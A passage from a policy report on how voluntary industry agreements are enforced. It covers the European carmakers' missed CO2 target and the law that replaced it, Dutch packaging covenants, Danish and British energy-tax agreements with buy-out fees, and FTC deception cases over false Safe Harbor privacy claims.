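The timing of Novo Nordisk's reforms does not point clearly to the suspension either. The company had begun building its compliance systems before it lost its membership, by the time the board considered the first audit. More than a year into the suspension, the board still doubted that the company was serious. It satisfied the board only after repeated audits, vetting of its materials, quarterly reports and a great deal of bad press, and nobody can separate the effect of the suspension from the effects of these other pressures. The PMCPA can audit companies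 without any suspension, so the most useful comparison would be with companies that had audits alone. Even then, the published evidence covers the board's confidence in the company's systems, not how often its marketing broke the code.

The late payers' improvement is better documented because they had to publish figures, but its cause is also uncertain. The Small Business Commissioner's *Quarterly update* says that Interserve Construction had cut the number of payments taking more than 60 days by 10% in the second half of 2018, under a plan agreed with the CICM. Private dialogue had therefore produced some improvement before the company's suspension in April 2019. From September 2019 the government began to consider payment records when awarding large contracts, which gave construction companies a much stronger financial reason to pay on time. And any company suspended after an unusually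 poor half-year is likely to do better in the next one anyway. A fair test would compare the suspended signatories with large companies that had equally poor figures but had never signed, and the law already requires both groups to publish the necessary data.

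## European carmakers' missed carbon dioxide target

In 1998 Europe's carmakers promised that by 2008 the average new car they sold in the European Union would emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. The target applied to the industry as a whole, whereas the Prompt Payment Code set a standard for each company that signed it. The average in 2008 was 152.3 grams. Nobody paid a penalty, and by the end of that year the EU had almost finished writing a law to replace the promise.

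### The promise and its conditions

The average new car sold in the EU in 1995 emitted 186 g/km of carbon dioxide. EU governments wanted to cut this to 120 g/km by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The European Commission planned to achieve most of the cut through an agreement with the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA), and the rest through fuel-economy labels and car taxes. The European Parliament objected to using an agreement and called for legal limits instead.

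The European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) reproduces the commitment that ACEA sent in July 1998. Eleven manufacturers supported it, including BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. The target was a 25% cut in carbon dioxide emissions from 1995 levels. *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment, equates this to 6.0 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres.

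ACEA made its commitments on the assumption that, as long as it honoured them, they would be a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation of fuel consumption or carbon dioxide. It also assumed that oil companies would supply cleaner fuels, that foreign competitors would make equivalent efforts, and that nothing would hamper the spread of direct-injection engines. If any of these assumptions failed, the two sides would review the target.

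The European Commission replied with the *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999). The Commission intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it, unless it was satisfied that the causes were outside ACEA's control. It would judge progress mainly against a range of 165 to 170 g/km for 2003. ACEA had offered this range but stated that it was not "a commitment of any sort".

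The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, also promised in 1999 to reach 140 g/km, but they had until 2009 to do so.

### Ten years of figures

Breaches of this promise were easy to see, at least for the industry as a whole, because national governments supplied data on newly registered cars and the European Commission published a report every year. The Commission and ACEA jointly reviewed the assumptions behind the target. The averages below come from the Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010). The figures for the three associations include a 0.7% reduction to allow for a change in the test procedure, while those for all new cars do not.

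| Year | ACEA (g/km) | JAMA (g/km) | KAMA (g/km) | All new cars (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 | 172.2 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 | 169.7 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 | 167.2 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 | 165.5 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 | 163.4 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 | 162.4 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 | 161.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 | 158.7 |
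| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 | 153.6 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 | 145.7 |

ACEA did better than its 2003 range, but the range was undemanding. Steady cuts from 186 g/km in 1995 to 140 g/km in 2008 would have reached about 158 g/km in 2003. ACEA had justified the looser range by predicting that progress would start slowly and speed up as new fuels and engines reached the market. Instead, progress slowed. After 2003 its members needed to cut 4.5 g/km a year, but they cut only 2.8 g/km in total over the next three years.

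Officials expected carmakers to miss the target. In its report on the 2004 figures, the European Commission called the growing gap between required and actual progress "a cause of concern". An anonymous EU source told the trade publication Just Auto that ACEA would end up between 145 and 148 g/km, and said this was common knowledge within the Commission but "politically incorrect to say". ACEA's actual figure was above that range.

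On 7 February 2007, almost two years before the deadline, the European Commission announced that it would legislate. Its *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) states that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed". By 2004, nine years into a thirteen-year programme, average emissions from all new cars had fallen by 12.4%, about half of the promised 25%. But the Commission's main argument was that the EU would miss its own 120 g/km goal for 2012, which ACEA had never promised to meet.

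In its final assessment, in November 2010, the Commission concluded that ACEA had missed its target and that JAMA and KAMA had come "very close" to theirs. This comparison makes the Asian manufacturers look somewhat better than they should. In 2008 the three associations were within 2.2 grams of one another, and JAMA and KAMA then had an extra year, in which a recession pushed buyers towards smaller cars. Strictly speaking, they still missed their targets. Even so, ACEA was more than five grams above the target in 2009, and its competitors had started the decade with much higher emissions.

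### Why nobody could be punished

When the Commission confirmed the breach, the replacement law was already a year and a half old. The Commission would have had nobody to punish even if it had confirmed the breach promptly.

ACEA had made the promise, but meeting it depended on its members, who had agreed only to "make every endeavour to contribute". The recommendation asked them to reach the target "collectively", and no document assigned any of them a share. If Fiat had averaged 135 g/km and BMW 180 g/km, nobody could have said that BMW had broken its commitment, because the agreement set no average for BMW. For the same reason, a consumer authority would have struggled to find a firm promise by any one company that the company's adverts could misrepresent.

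The agreement also kept companies' results out of official reports. ACEA's stated reason was to avoid distorting competition. EU law already required dealers to display each model's emissions, so an outsider with sales figures could have estimated a company's average. But there was no company target to compare it with, which made public criticism much less effective than it was against the late payers. Some environmental agreements include penalties for individual companies, but this one relied entirely on the threat of legislation.

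That threat applied equally to every company, including any that had made its share of the cuts. Suppose a manufacturer with 5% of ACEA's sales cuts its own average by 20 grams. It pays the whole cost, but the industry's average falls by one gram. If this helps to prevent a law, its competitors benefit as much as it does.

However, free-riding need not ruin an agreement. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, work through an example with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units and makes a profit of $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and will tax both firms if they miss this target, which would leave each with $64. If both cut to 8 units, each makes $96. But if one firm does nothing and the other cuts to 6, the first keeps its $100 and the second makes $84. The second firm would prefer that both cut, but $84 is still better than the $64 it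 would make under the tax.

The industry therefore meets the target with one firm making all the cuts. This costs society more than an equal split would, because each further cut is more expensive than the last. A stricter target makes the agreement fragile. At 12 units, a firm that makes all the cuts earns $36, the same as it would after the tax, so it loses nothing by letting the agreement fail.

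ACEA's 25% cut was demanding, and none of its eleven manufacturers was large enough to achieve it on behalf of the others. Dawson and Segerson's result suggests that some companies might still have cut their emissions deeply, but that the group could easily have fallen short.

### When a company keeps a promise made under threat

The standard economic account of such bargains is by Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. It has three players: a company that pollutes, a regulator that offers it a voluntary target, and a legislature that may pass a law if the two cannot agree. Nobody knows beforehand whether the legislature will act. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching notes based on Charles Kolstad's environmental economics textbook, gives the simplest version of the company's choice. It accepts the voluntary target if

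cost of the voluntary target ≤ probability of legislation × cost of the legislated target.

Similarly, the regulator may accept a weaker target than a law would set, because the agreement is certain and the law is not. Voluntary cuts may also be cheaper if the company can choose its own methods. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), an earlier version of the work, found that with a single company, some agreement always benefits both sides. The agreement is generally stricter when a law is more likely. With several companies, free-riding can prevent an agreement.

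In an example with invented numbers, a law would cost a carmaker €1,000 million, and the company thinks the law has a 60% chance of passing. The expected cost of refusing to cooperate is therefore €600 million. Meeting the voluntary target would cost €500 million, so the company signs.

Two years later, the company has spent €100 million and has €400 million still to spend. Politicians have turned to other matters, and the company now puts the chance of a law at 30%, even if it stops work. Stopping therefore has an expected cost of €300 million, which makes keeping the promise the more expensive choice, although neither the target nor the technology has changed. The company would continue only if it put the chance of a law at 40% or more.

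This calculation assumes that keeping the promise prevents the law, but one company in a collective agreement has much less influence. If its own effort lowers the chance of legislation from 30% to 27%, the company saves an expected €30 million, far less than the €400 million it would have to spend. A threat that is large for the industry may therefore give an individual member little reason to act.

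Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, adds the effect of delay. Most voluntary agreements are not legally binding, so the regulator can respond to a breach only by starting to legislate, and the company bears the cost years later. At an interest rate of 8%, a cost of €1,000 million due in eight years is equivalent to about €540 million today. A company that discounts the future heavily may sign with no intention of complying, just to postpone the law.

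Companies can also lower the chance of a law through their own actions. Segerson and Miceli treat that chance as fixed. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), which cites the car agreements as an example, the regulator has to put effort into getting a law passed. If companies have already made some emissions cuts, there is less to gain from a law, so the regulator tries less hard. Companies in the model make these cuts before negotiating, but early progress under an agreement could have the same effect.

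ACEA's record is consistent with carmakers doing less as the threat of a law weakened. Emissions fell quickly at first and ACEA passed the 2003 checkpoint, but progress then almost stopped while officials avoided saying in public that the target was out of reach. The carmakers may instead have slowed because they had used up the cheapest improvements, and nobody measured how likely they thought a law was.

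The model also shows a problem with the Commission's decision to legislate before the deadline. Once a law was almost certain, carmakers could no longer prevent it by keeping their promise. Their remaining reason to cut emissions was to prepare for the law.

### The industry's defence

Carmakers argued that customers wanted larger cars and that safety equipment made cars heavier. Heavier cars need more energy to move, so engine improvements had to offset the extra weight before they could reduce emissions.

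The Commission's own review supports part of this. The Commission found that new cars had become "significantly bigger and more powerful" between 1995 and 2004, and that better technology had delivered most of the reduction in emissions. Governments had done little to influence buyers. Fuel-economy labels varied widely in quality between countries and had no visible effect. In 2005 the Commission had proposed factoring carbon dioxide into car taxes across the EU, but national governments had not adopted the plan. In another communication, the Commission questioned whether relying on vehicle technology alone was cost-effective.

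But ACEA had said in 1998 that it could reach 140 g/km without additional tax measures. The assumptions it listed covered fuels, competition and technology, and did not include customers continuing to prefer small cars. The joint monitoring covered the effect of new regulations on emissions, so ACEA could use it to raise the problem if new safety rules made the target harder to reach.

Safety explains the cars' extra weight better than their extra power. Manufacturers chose which models to develop and advertise, so they helped shape the demand they blamed for the missed target. The Commission noted that car prices had risen by less than inflation while cars grew larger. Some of the engineering progress had gone into size and speed.

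JAMA and KAMA sold to the same European customers under the same safety rules as ACEA. Between 2000 and 2008, their average emissions fell by 25.9 and 32.7 grams, compared with 16.9 for ACEA. JAMA and KAMA had more room to improve, and European makers of large luxury cars faced a harder task than companies selling mainly small ones. Still, all three associations were at almost the same level by 2008, so the market cannot explain ACEA's slower progress.

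The 2008 figures are the strongest evidence against the carmakers' defence. Emissions from new cars fell by 3.3% that year, the largest drop since monitoring began. According to a European Parliament summary, the economic crisis may have contributed, but new cars had not become substantially smaller. Carmakers could evidently cut emissions faster than they had between 2003 and 2006 without persuading Europeans to give up large cars. Demand for those cars made the target more expensive to meet, but it does not excuse the long stall in progress.

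### Regulation 443/2009

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009*, adopted on 23 April 2009, set a target of 130 g/km for the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. Other measures, such as better tyres and more biofuel, were supposed to save the equivalent of another 10 g/km. The regulation also set a target of 95 g/km from 2020.

Each manufacturer received its own target, based on the weight of the cars it sold. Heavier cars could emit more than lighter ones, as long as the average for the whole market was 130 g/km. This addressed one of the industry's complaints while still holding each manufacturer responsible for its own emissions. From 2011 the Commission had to publish every manufacturer's target and result each year.

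A carmaker that missed the target automatically owed a charge for each new car it sold. Until 2018 the charge was €5 for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for every gram after that. From 2019 every excess gram cost €95. A company that sold a million cars in a year and missed by four grams would owe €140 million under the first scale and €380 million under the second. Under the first scale, a miss as large as ACEA's in 2008 would have cost about €930 per car.

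Manufacturers could still meet their targets together by forming a pool, which the Commission would treat as one company. But the pool had to name a manager responsible for paying any charge, and show that the manager could pay. The 1998 agreement set an industry-wide target but made no one responsible for paying if the industry missed it.

The law took effect gradually. In 2012 only 65% of a manufacturer's new cars counted towards its average, rising to 75% in 2013, 80% in 2014 and 100% from 2015. The requirement that applied in full from 2015 was only 10 g/km stricter than the one ACEA had promised for 2008. The Commission admitted in 2010 that the EU was unlikely to reach the equivalent of 120 g/km by 2012. The voluntary agreement had suited an industry that wanted to postpone regulation fairly well, since almost fourteen years passed between ACEA's promise and the first year in which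 a company could incur a charge.

The law's first step required little of carmakers. The Commission calculated that 65% of the new cars registered in 2009 already averaged less than 130 g/km, so the industry as a whole had met the 2012 requirement three years early, although individual companies might not have.

Emissions fell faster once a law was on the way. ACEA's average dropped by 9.5 grams between 2000 and 2006 and by 14.6 grams between 2006 and 2009. The Commission thought manufacturers might have begun to prepare for the new standard. However, new models take years to develop, and in 2009 both the recession and government payments for scrapping old cars changed what people bought. The law probably accounts for some of the improvement, but its share cannot be determined from these figures. The figures also end before the penalties began, so they cover only the period when the law was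 approaching.

All of these averages come from laboratory tests, and emissions on the road fell by less. According to ACEA, a new test procedure raised official emissions by an average of 9% without any change in the cars. A test can also understate emissions and make a fleet look cleaner than it is. The carmakers' promise and the regulation both relied on laboratory figures, so making the target binding did not solve this problem. It gave companies a stronger financial reason to do well in the test, whether or not their cars improved as much on the road. To address this weakness, the regulation required the Commission to review the test by 2014 and propose changes that would reflect cars' real emissions. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2009/443* records that the law stayed in force until the end of 2019.

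## Environmental agreements backed by contracts, permits or tax rebates

No individual company faced a penalty when European carmakers missed their collective carbon dioxide target. Environmental agreements in the Netherlands, Denmark and the United Kingdom gave companies more to lose. The Dutch government wrote its agreements as contracts and linked many of them to factories' environmental permits. Denmark and the United Kingdom reduced energy taxes for companies that signed agreements, and could withdraw the reduction if a company broke its agreement.

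The threat of losing a tax reduction achieves little if the agreed target is weak. Suppose a factory's energy use per tonne of output falls by 1.5% a year because it replaces worn-out machines with newer ones. After ten years it uses about 14% less energy per tonne. If its agreement required a 10% cut over that period, the factory keeps its tax reduction without doing anything extra. Official reports usually cover only whether companies met their targets. To find out whether the targets required more than companies would have done anyway, researchers need to compare these companies with similar ones that had no target.

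### Dutch covenants as contracts

Dutch environmental covenants were generally contracts under private law, so either side could in principle ask a civil court to enforce them. Manufacturers also faced pressure through their permits. A company that joined a covenant typically drew up an environmental plan, which the local or provincial authority could use to set the company's permit conditions. If the company did not join or ignored its plan, the authority could impose stricter conditions and enforce them through the permit, without suing over the covenant.

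There is no well-known case of the Dutch state suing a company for breaching a covenant. The packaging covenants of 1991 to 2005 show how difficult such a case could have been. Permits were little help with packaging because they cover what a factory does on its site, not what customers do with empty bottles.

The second packaging covenant was backed by a law instead. A Dutch regulation already required producers and importers to meet recycling and recovery targets (European Commission, 1999). Signatories had to reach higher targets, and in return the government released them from the regulation's notification and reporting duties. A company that left the covenant would have faced more paperwork but lower targets.

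### The packaging covenants' targets and results

According to Commissie Verpakkingen's *Jaarverslag 2005* (2006), the final report of the committee that assessed the covenants, the largest gains came under the first covenant, between 1991 and 1997. Most large Dutch companies took part, and by 1994 the country had already met the targets of the first EU packaging directive, except the one for recycling plastics. The covenant was not the only cause of these gains, because the easiest improvements were still available then and nearly all municipalities were introducing separate collection of paper, glass and other household waste.

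The second covenant, from 1998 to 2002, covered every producer and importer with more than four employees that put over 50,000 kg of packaging on the market. Despite the wider membership, the recycling rate was 62% in 1998 and 61% in 2002.

The third covenant set new targets for 2005. In the table, "recovered" packaging includes packaging that companies burned in place of other fuels. The totals exclude wood.

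| Packaging | Result in 2002 | Result in 2005 | Target for 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and card recycled | 69% | 72% | 75% |
| Glass recycled | 79% | 78% | 90% |
| Metals recycled | 80% | 84% | 80% |
| Plastics recycled | 16% | 22% | 30% |
| Wood recycled | 30% | 39% | 25% |
| **Total recycled** | 61% | 63% | 70% |
| **Total recovered** | 65% | 66% | 73% |

Industry met the targets for metals and wood, but it had already reached both in 2002, the year the covenant began. Metals recycling later improved mainly because more mixed waste went to incinerators, where magnets could pick out the metal, and less went to landfill. Industry missed every recycling target in the table that required an improvement on 2002.

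The covenant also limited the growth of packaging to two-thirds of economic growth. The economy grew by 12.2% from 1999 to 2005, which allowed packaging to grow by about 8.1%, but packaging grew by 10.4%. The Netherlands burned or buried 959,000 tonnes of packaging waste in 2005, against an agreed maximum of 850,000. The industry's organisation partly blamed a German ban on landfilling untreated waste, which had made it harder to sell Dutch waste as fuel. The committee rejected this explanation because the ban had also encouraged companies to separate more plastic for recycling. It put the net loss from the ban at about 8,000 tonnes, a small part of the 109,000-tonne excess.

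The plastics target would have given the state its best case in court. The covenant divided the 30% target into a firm obligation to achieve 27% and an obligation to try for the other three points. The result was 22%, five points below the firm obligation. Even so, the state would have had to sue an industry association, because the association had promised the result. The association could have replied that the 22% was a minimum estimate, as the committee itself acknowledged.

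A claim over glass would have been weaker. The glass industry's promise to recycle 90% applied only if it received enough separately collected glass. The association of municipalities had promised to encourage households to hand in 90% of their glass, but the covenant did not require anyone to measure this. The committee could not tell whether the municipalities had kept their promise, so it would have been hard to prove that the industry had broken its own. On litter, industry had promised to cut the number of cans and small bottles by 80% from 50 million, but the agreed counting method turned out to be unable to detect the yearly change.

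In April 2005, before the final results were in, the government published a decree with legally binding recycling targets, which took effect on 1 January 2006. The committee concluded that higher recycling rates needed major changes in how the country collected waste, and that a covenant could hardly force anyone to make them. It still considered the covenants much cheaper than other countries' packaging schemes. Industry soon asked the government to lower the decree's target for glass to 85%.

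*Evaluating the impacts of packaging policy in The Netherlands* reaches a similar view by comparing packaging use with what population growth alone would have produced. It found that Dutch policy reduced the volume of packaging until 1999, but that packaging grew faster than the baseline after 2000. Population is a crude baseline, since people also buy more as they get richer. In *Negotiated Agreements*, a master's thesis on the third covenant, Toovey (2006) blames its poor results partly on a lack of incentives for industry, which had signed a contract but had little to gain financially from keeping it.

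### Denmark's carbon tax rebate

In 1996, Denmark introduced energy agreements alongside new green taxes on business. According to *A Policy Analysis of Voluntary Agreements for Energy Efficiency in Industry*, an energy-intensive company could get its carbon dioxide tax reimbursed if it signed an agreement with the regulator. A company that broke the agreement could lose the rebate or have to repay it. The same analysis describes another programme, for companies with more than 1,500 employees, that relied on national surveys and had no sanctions.

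A company with a tax rebate owes the full tax by law and pays less only because of the agreement, so the government doesn't have to prove that a breach caused damage. Companies that use more energy have more to lose if the rebate is withdrawn.

It is unclear how often the Danish authorities withdrew or reclaimed a rebate. A low number could mean either that companies kept their agreements or that officials were reluctant to send large tax bills to employers.

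The evidence on energy savings mostly concerns the whole package of taxes, subsidies and agreements. The International Energy Agency's *Subsidies to industry* reports on a 2000 evaluation. In 1995 the government had forecast that the package would reduce carbon dioxide emissions by 3.9%, and the evaluators put the actual reduction at 3.8%. They judged the taxes economically effective but the administrative costs of the agreements too high, and the government adjusted the agreements as a result. The emissions figures do not show how much the agreements contributed, because the taxes alone could have produced most of the reduction.

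An agreement's effect also depends on what companies promised. According to Ellegaard Vejen and Petersen's *25 years of experiences with the voluntary agreement scheme for large industries*, the policy grew out of analysis showing that industry could cut emissions cost-effectively. If a new boiler pays for itself in three years, a well-run company might buy it without an agreement. The agreement adds something only if the company would otherwise have overlooked the boiler, put off buying it or wanted a quicker return.

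A later Danish scheme, which offered relief from an electricity tax, dealt with this partly by requiring companies to keep looking for savings. IEA's *Voluntary energy saving agreement* lists the conditions. A company had to carry out efficiency measures, maintain an energy management system, conduct special investigations and submit annual reports, including audit reports from an outside certifier. Officials can check whether a company has met these conditions more easily than they can work out how much energy it would otherwise have used, but a company can complete every investigation on time and still save little energy.

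### Britain's levy discount and the buy-out fee

The United Kingdom has published much better figures on missed targets. In 2001 it introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use, together with Climate Change Agreements for energy-intensive industries. Each industry's trade association negotiates a target with the government, and companies then accept targets of their own. A company that meets its target receives a certificate entitling it to a discount on the levy for the next period. The discount was 80% at first and is currently up to 92% on electricity and 89% on gas.

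Since 2013, a company that misses its target under a climate change agreement has been able to keep its tax discount by paying a buy-out fee. The Environment Agency's *Managing a climate change agreement (CCA)* states that if the company does not pay by the deadline, the agency withdraws its certificate and the company can no longer claim the discount. The agency does not have to go to court or show that the company acted in bad faith.

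The fee depends on how far the company's emissions exceeded the target. DESNZ's *Climate Change Agreements* (2026), a technical annex from the energy department, gives the formula for the current scheme:

fee = price per tonne × (tonnes above target − surplus tonnes from the previous period).

The price for 2026 is £37 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Suppose a factory burns only natural gas and has no surplus to use. At its actual level of production, its target allows it 10 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 2026, but it uses 11 million. Each kWh of gas counts as 0.18254 kg of emissions, so the extra million counts as 182.54 tonnes. The factory's fee is 182.54 × £37, or about £6,754.

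The discount is worth far more than the fee, so paying the fee is an easy decision. The full levy on gas is 0.801p per kWh, and the discount removes 89% of it, or about 0.713p. If the factory uses another 11 million kWh the following year, the discount saves it about £78,400.

This happens because the government sets the price by averaging what the discount is worth per tonne of emissions for electricity (about £34.93) and gas (about £39.04). A company that misses its target therefore pays back roughly the discount on its excess energy and keeps the discount on the rest. For most companies, the fee is the incentive to save energy, and the threat of losing the whole discount makes them pay it. The factory would save the extra million kWh only if doing so cost less than £6,754 plus the price of the gas.

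Under this scheme, the agreement therefore allows companies to miss a target if they pay. The sanction applies to companies that neither meet the target nor pay.

### How many companies missed, paid or lost the discount

The Environment Agency's *Climate change agreements* (2025) gives the results for each target period since 2013. It counts "target units", each a site or group of sites run by the same company.

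| Target period | Price per tonne | Units sent a buy-out notice | Paid by the deadline | Not paid by the deadline | Fees received by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | £12 | 1,627 | 1,420 | 207 | £22.1m |
| 2015–2016 | £12 | 1,321 | 1,216 | 105 | £22.2m |
| 2017–2018 | £14 | 1,394 | 1,245 | 149 | £28.9m |
| 2019–2020 | £14 | 1,343 | 1,218 | 125 | £33.1m |
| 2021–2022 | £18 | 1,840 | 1,590 | 250 | £44.9m |
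| 2024 | £25 | 1,787 | 1,502 | 285 | £40.2m |

In the three periods from 2015 to 2020, companies could use surpluses from earlier periods to cover a shortfall, so the lower number of notices in those years does not prove that more companies met their targets.

At least some of the 285 units that had not paid by the deadline for 2024 lost the discount only temporarily. If a company paid late, the agency certified its sites from the day the money arrived, so it lost the discount only for the weeks or months in between. The agency's figures do not show how many never paid. The share paying on time fell from 91% for 2019–2020 to 84% for 2024, while the fee rose from £14 to £25. Some companies may have found the fee too high for what they got in return, and others may have been closing or short of cash.

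Companies that fail to report can also be fined, but fines play a small part. After the 2021–2022 period, the agency took action against 21 operators for not reporting. Fourteen chose to end their agreements, and the agency waived the penalty for five that reported within ten working days. It gives the value of only one penalty, which was £1,668.08.

Of the 3,239 units in the scheme that reported on time, 54.5% missed their 2024 targets. But the combined emissions of all 3,239 were 23.0% below the 2018 baseline, adjusted for changes in production. Meeting every target exactly would have required a reduction of only 9.7%. Units that beat their targets had a combined surplus of 5.69 million tonnes, while the others had a combined shortfall of 2.21 million. A single unit accounted for about 12% of the surplus.

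The total could be evidence of success or a sign that some targets were far too easy. The agency does not try to settle this, and says it has not considered how much of the change the agreements caused.

### Whether the targets demanded anything extra

*Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, a 2003 OECD review of case studies, concludes that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary schemes is "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low". The review included some schemes that governments had combined with other policies. Britain's first round of agreements, which ran from 2001, seemed to be a counterexample. In its first three target periods, 88%, 98% and 99% of target units complied.

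*The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) makes those figures look much less impressive. By the end of 2002, companies in the scheme had reported savings of 4.5 million tonnes of carbon a year, against a target of 2.5 million by 2010, but 2.6 million tonnes of the savings came from a collapse in steel production. More than two-thirds of industries had chosen a baseline year before 2000, some as early as 1990, so improvements that companies had made years before the scheme existed counted towards their targets.

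The forecasts used to judge the targets were also uncertain. The agreements required energy efficiency to improve by an average of 11% between 2000 and 2010. The government expected only a 4.8% improvement without them, which made the targets look demanding. But another forecast for British industry was 9.5%, and a third, which included the effect of the levy, was 11.5%. If the third forecast was right, the average company could have met its target without doing anything unusual.

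The government left companies that missed their targets several ways to keep their 80% tax discount. A company could buy emission allowances on a British carbon market, where they were cheap, mostly between £2 and £4 per tonne of carbon dioxide. If its industry as a whole met the target, the company kept its discount without buying anything. About 250 target units benefited from this rule in 2004.

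Martin and colleagues then compared factories in the scheme with factories that paid the full levy. Large energy users had more reason to join, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers instead used the scheme's eligibility rules, which depended on older pollution laws and not on energy use. For example, plants that made glass containers were eligible but plants that recycled them were not, though both used a great deal of energy. Before the levy, eligible and ineligible plants had followed similar trends.

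After 2001, the plants paying the full tax reduced their energy intensity and electricity use more than those with agreements. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of the full tax on jobs, revenue or closures, so the discount did not seem to have protected industry from serious harm. An earlier government study estimated that the discount cost £366 million a year in lost tax revenue, or 44% of what the levy raised in 2003.

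The comparison shows that the agreements saved less than the tax they replaced, though they might still have been better than having neither. Paul Ekins and Ben Etheridge argued in 2006 that the agreements achieved more than the full levy would have done alone, because managers found cheap savings once they started measuring their energy use. Martin and colleagues point out that this argument depends on the official savings being real, rather than the result of a pessimistic forecast of what companies would otherwise have done.

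BEIS's *Evaluation of second Climate Change Agreements scheme* (2020), which University College London researchers carried out for the government's business department, reached the opposite result for 2013 to 2016. Sites that had qualified under the pollution rules used 4.1% less electricity than comparable sites paying the full levy, but the researchers found no significant effect on their gas use. Sites that had qualified because their industries were energy-intensive used 11.4% less electricity and 12.6% less gas. Sites in the scheme paid only 10% of the levy on electricity, so they had less reason than the others to save it. If the estimates are right, something else in the agreements must have more than made up for this weaker incentive.

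The government also exempted metal and mineral processing from the levy in 2013–2014, which allowed some companies to leave the scheme without paying the tax. They went on to use 3.9% more electricity than sites that stayed. Leaving had little effect on their electricity tax bill, which was already very low, so the tax change probably doesn't explain the increase. The loss of their targets might, but they may instead have produced more, since their turnover was also 7.7% higher and their electricity use per pound of turnover was not significantly different.

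The two studies can both be right because they cover different schemes. The second scheme's targets seem to have been harder to meet. According to Cambridge Econometrics' *Evaluation of second Climate Change Agreements scheme*, only slightly more than half of target units met them between 2013 and 2018, although almost all participants had taken some action on energy efficiency. The BEIS researchers could match only 43% of participating sites to an electricity meter and 13% to a gas meter, so their findings on gas are especially uncertain.

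The scheme that began in January 2026 gives each site its own target, so a company can no longer offset a poor result at one factory with a good one at another. Battery-cell makers, plastics recyclers and spirits packagers should be able to join from January 2027, according to *Climate change agreements scheme* (2026), a note from the tax authority HMRC. The higher buy-out price will put more pressure on sites that are struggling to meet their targets, but none on sites that would have met their weak targets anyway.

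## False claims to follow a code: the US Federal Trade Commission and EU consumer law

When a company tells customers that it follows a voluntary code, deception law treats the statement like any other advertising claim. If the claim is false, a consumer authority can act even though the code is not legally binding, and without the contracts, permits or tax discounts that Dutch, Danish and British officials relied on. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought 39 cases of this kind over a single privacy scheme, but 36 were against companies that claimed a certification they did not hold. The FTC accused a company of breaking the scheme's principles in only three.

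### What counts as deception under Section 5

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC (2016) considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably under the circumstances and is material, meaning it would probably affect what consumers do or decide.

Suppose an online shop signs a code that forbids members to sell customers' data. It writes "We follow the Data Code" on its checkout page but sells the data anyway. That sentence is the representation. It is likely to mislead because a reasonable customer would conclude that the shop does not sell data. It is material if customers who knew the truth would have shopped elsewhere or withheld their phone numbers. The FTC does not have to show that any customer believed the claim or that the shop meant to lie.

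A pledge that a company writes for itself can be as enforceable as a code it signs. A 1983 FTC policy statement lists "failure to perform promised services" as an example of deception. In 2015 the FTC applied the same reasoning to Nomi Technologies, whose software tracked shoppers' movements around stores. According to IAPP's *The Ramirez legacy of enforcement at the FTC*, Nomi's privacy policy said that customers could opt out of the tracking, but the stores offered no way to do so.

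Edith Ramirez, then the FTC's chairwoman, told the Swiss government in a letter that the FTC Act does not cover banks, airlines, insurance or most non-profit organisations, among others (Ramirez, 2017).

### The Safe Harbor cases

European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that protect it less well. Under the Safe Harbor scheme, which the EU and the United States agreed in 2000, an American company could receive such data if it certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed a set of privacy principles, said so publicly, and renewed the certification every year. Nobody had to inspect the company first. Joining was voluntary, but Safe Harbor was the most popular of several legal ways to transfer data from Europe, and more than 4,300 companies held a certification by August 2015, according to Retail Consumer Products Law (2015).

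The FTC brought no cases in the first eight years. Ad Law Access' *Claiming Privacy Shield Participation on Your Website?* (2017) counts the settlements by year, and Ramirez separates false claims of certification from alleged breaches of the principles. Together they give this record:

| Period | Cases | False claim of certification | Broken principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
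| 2009–2013 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 2014 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 2015 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| **Total** | **39** | **36** | **3** |

The first group of settlements, in October 2009, was with six companies that had let their certifications lapse while still claiming to hold them, according to the Hunton Privacy Blog (2009). In January 2014, the FTC announced settlements with twelve more companies, including three American football teams. Less than two months earlier, the European Commission had urged the FTC to step up enforcement (Denvil, 2014, *FTC Settles Actions Against Twelve Companies for Improperly Representing Safe Harbor Certification*). The timing suggests that the sudden increase owed more to European pressure than to any change in how companies behaved.

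Thirteen more companies settled with the FTC in August 2015. Some had let their certifications lapse and others had never applied. By then the FTC had said publicly that it was checking company websites at random, according to Robinson+Cole's *FTC settles false safe harbor allegations with thirteen companies*. Unlike the ASA or DIGI, the FTC did not have to wait for a complaint.

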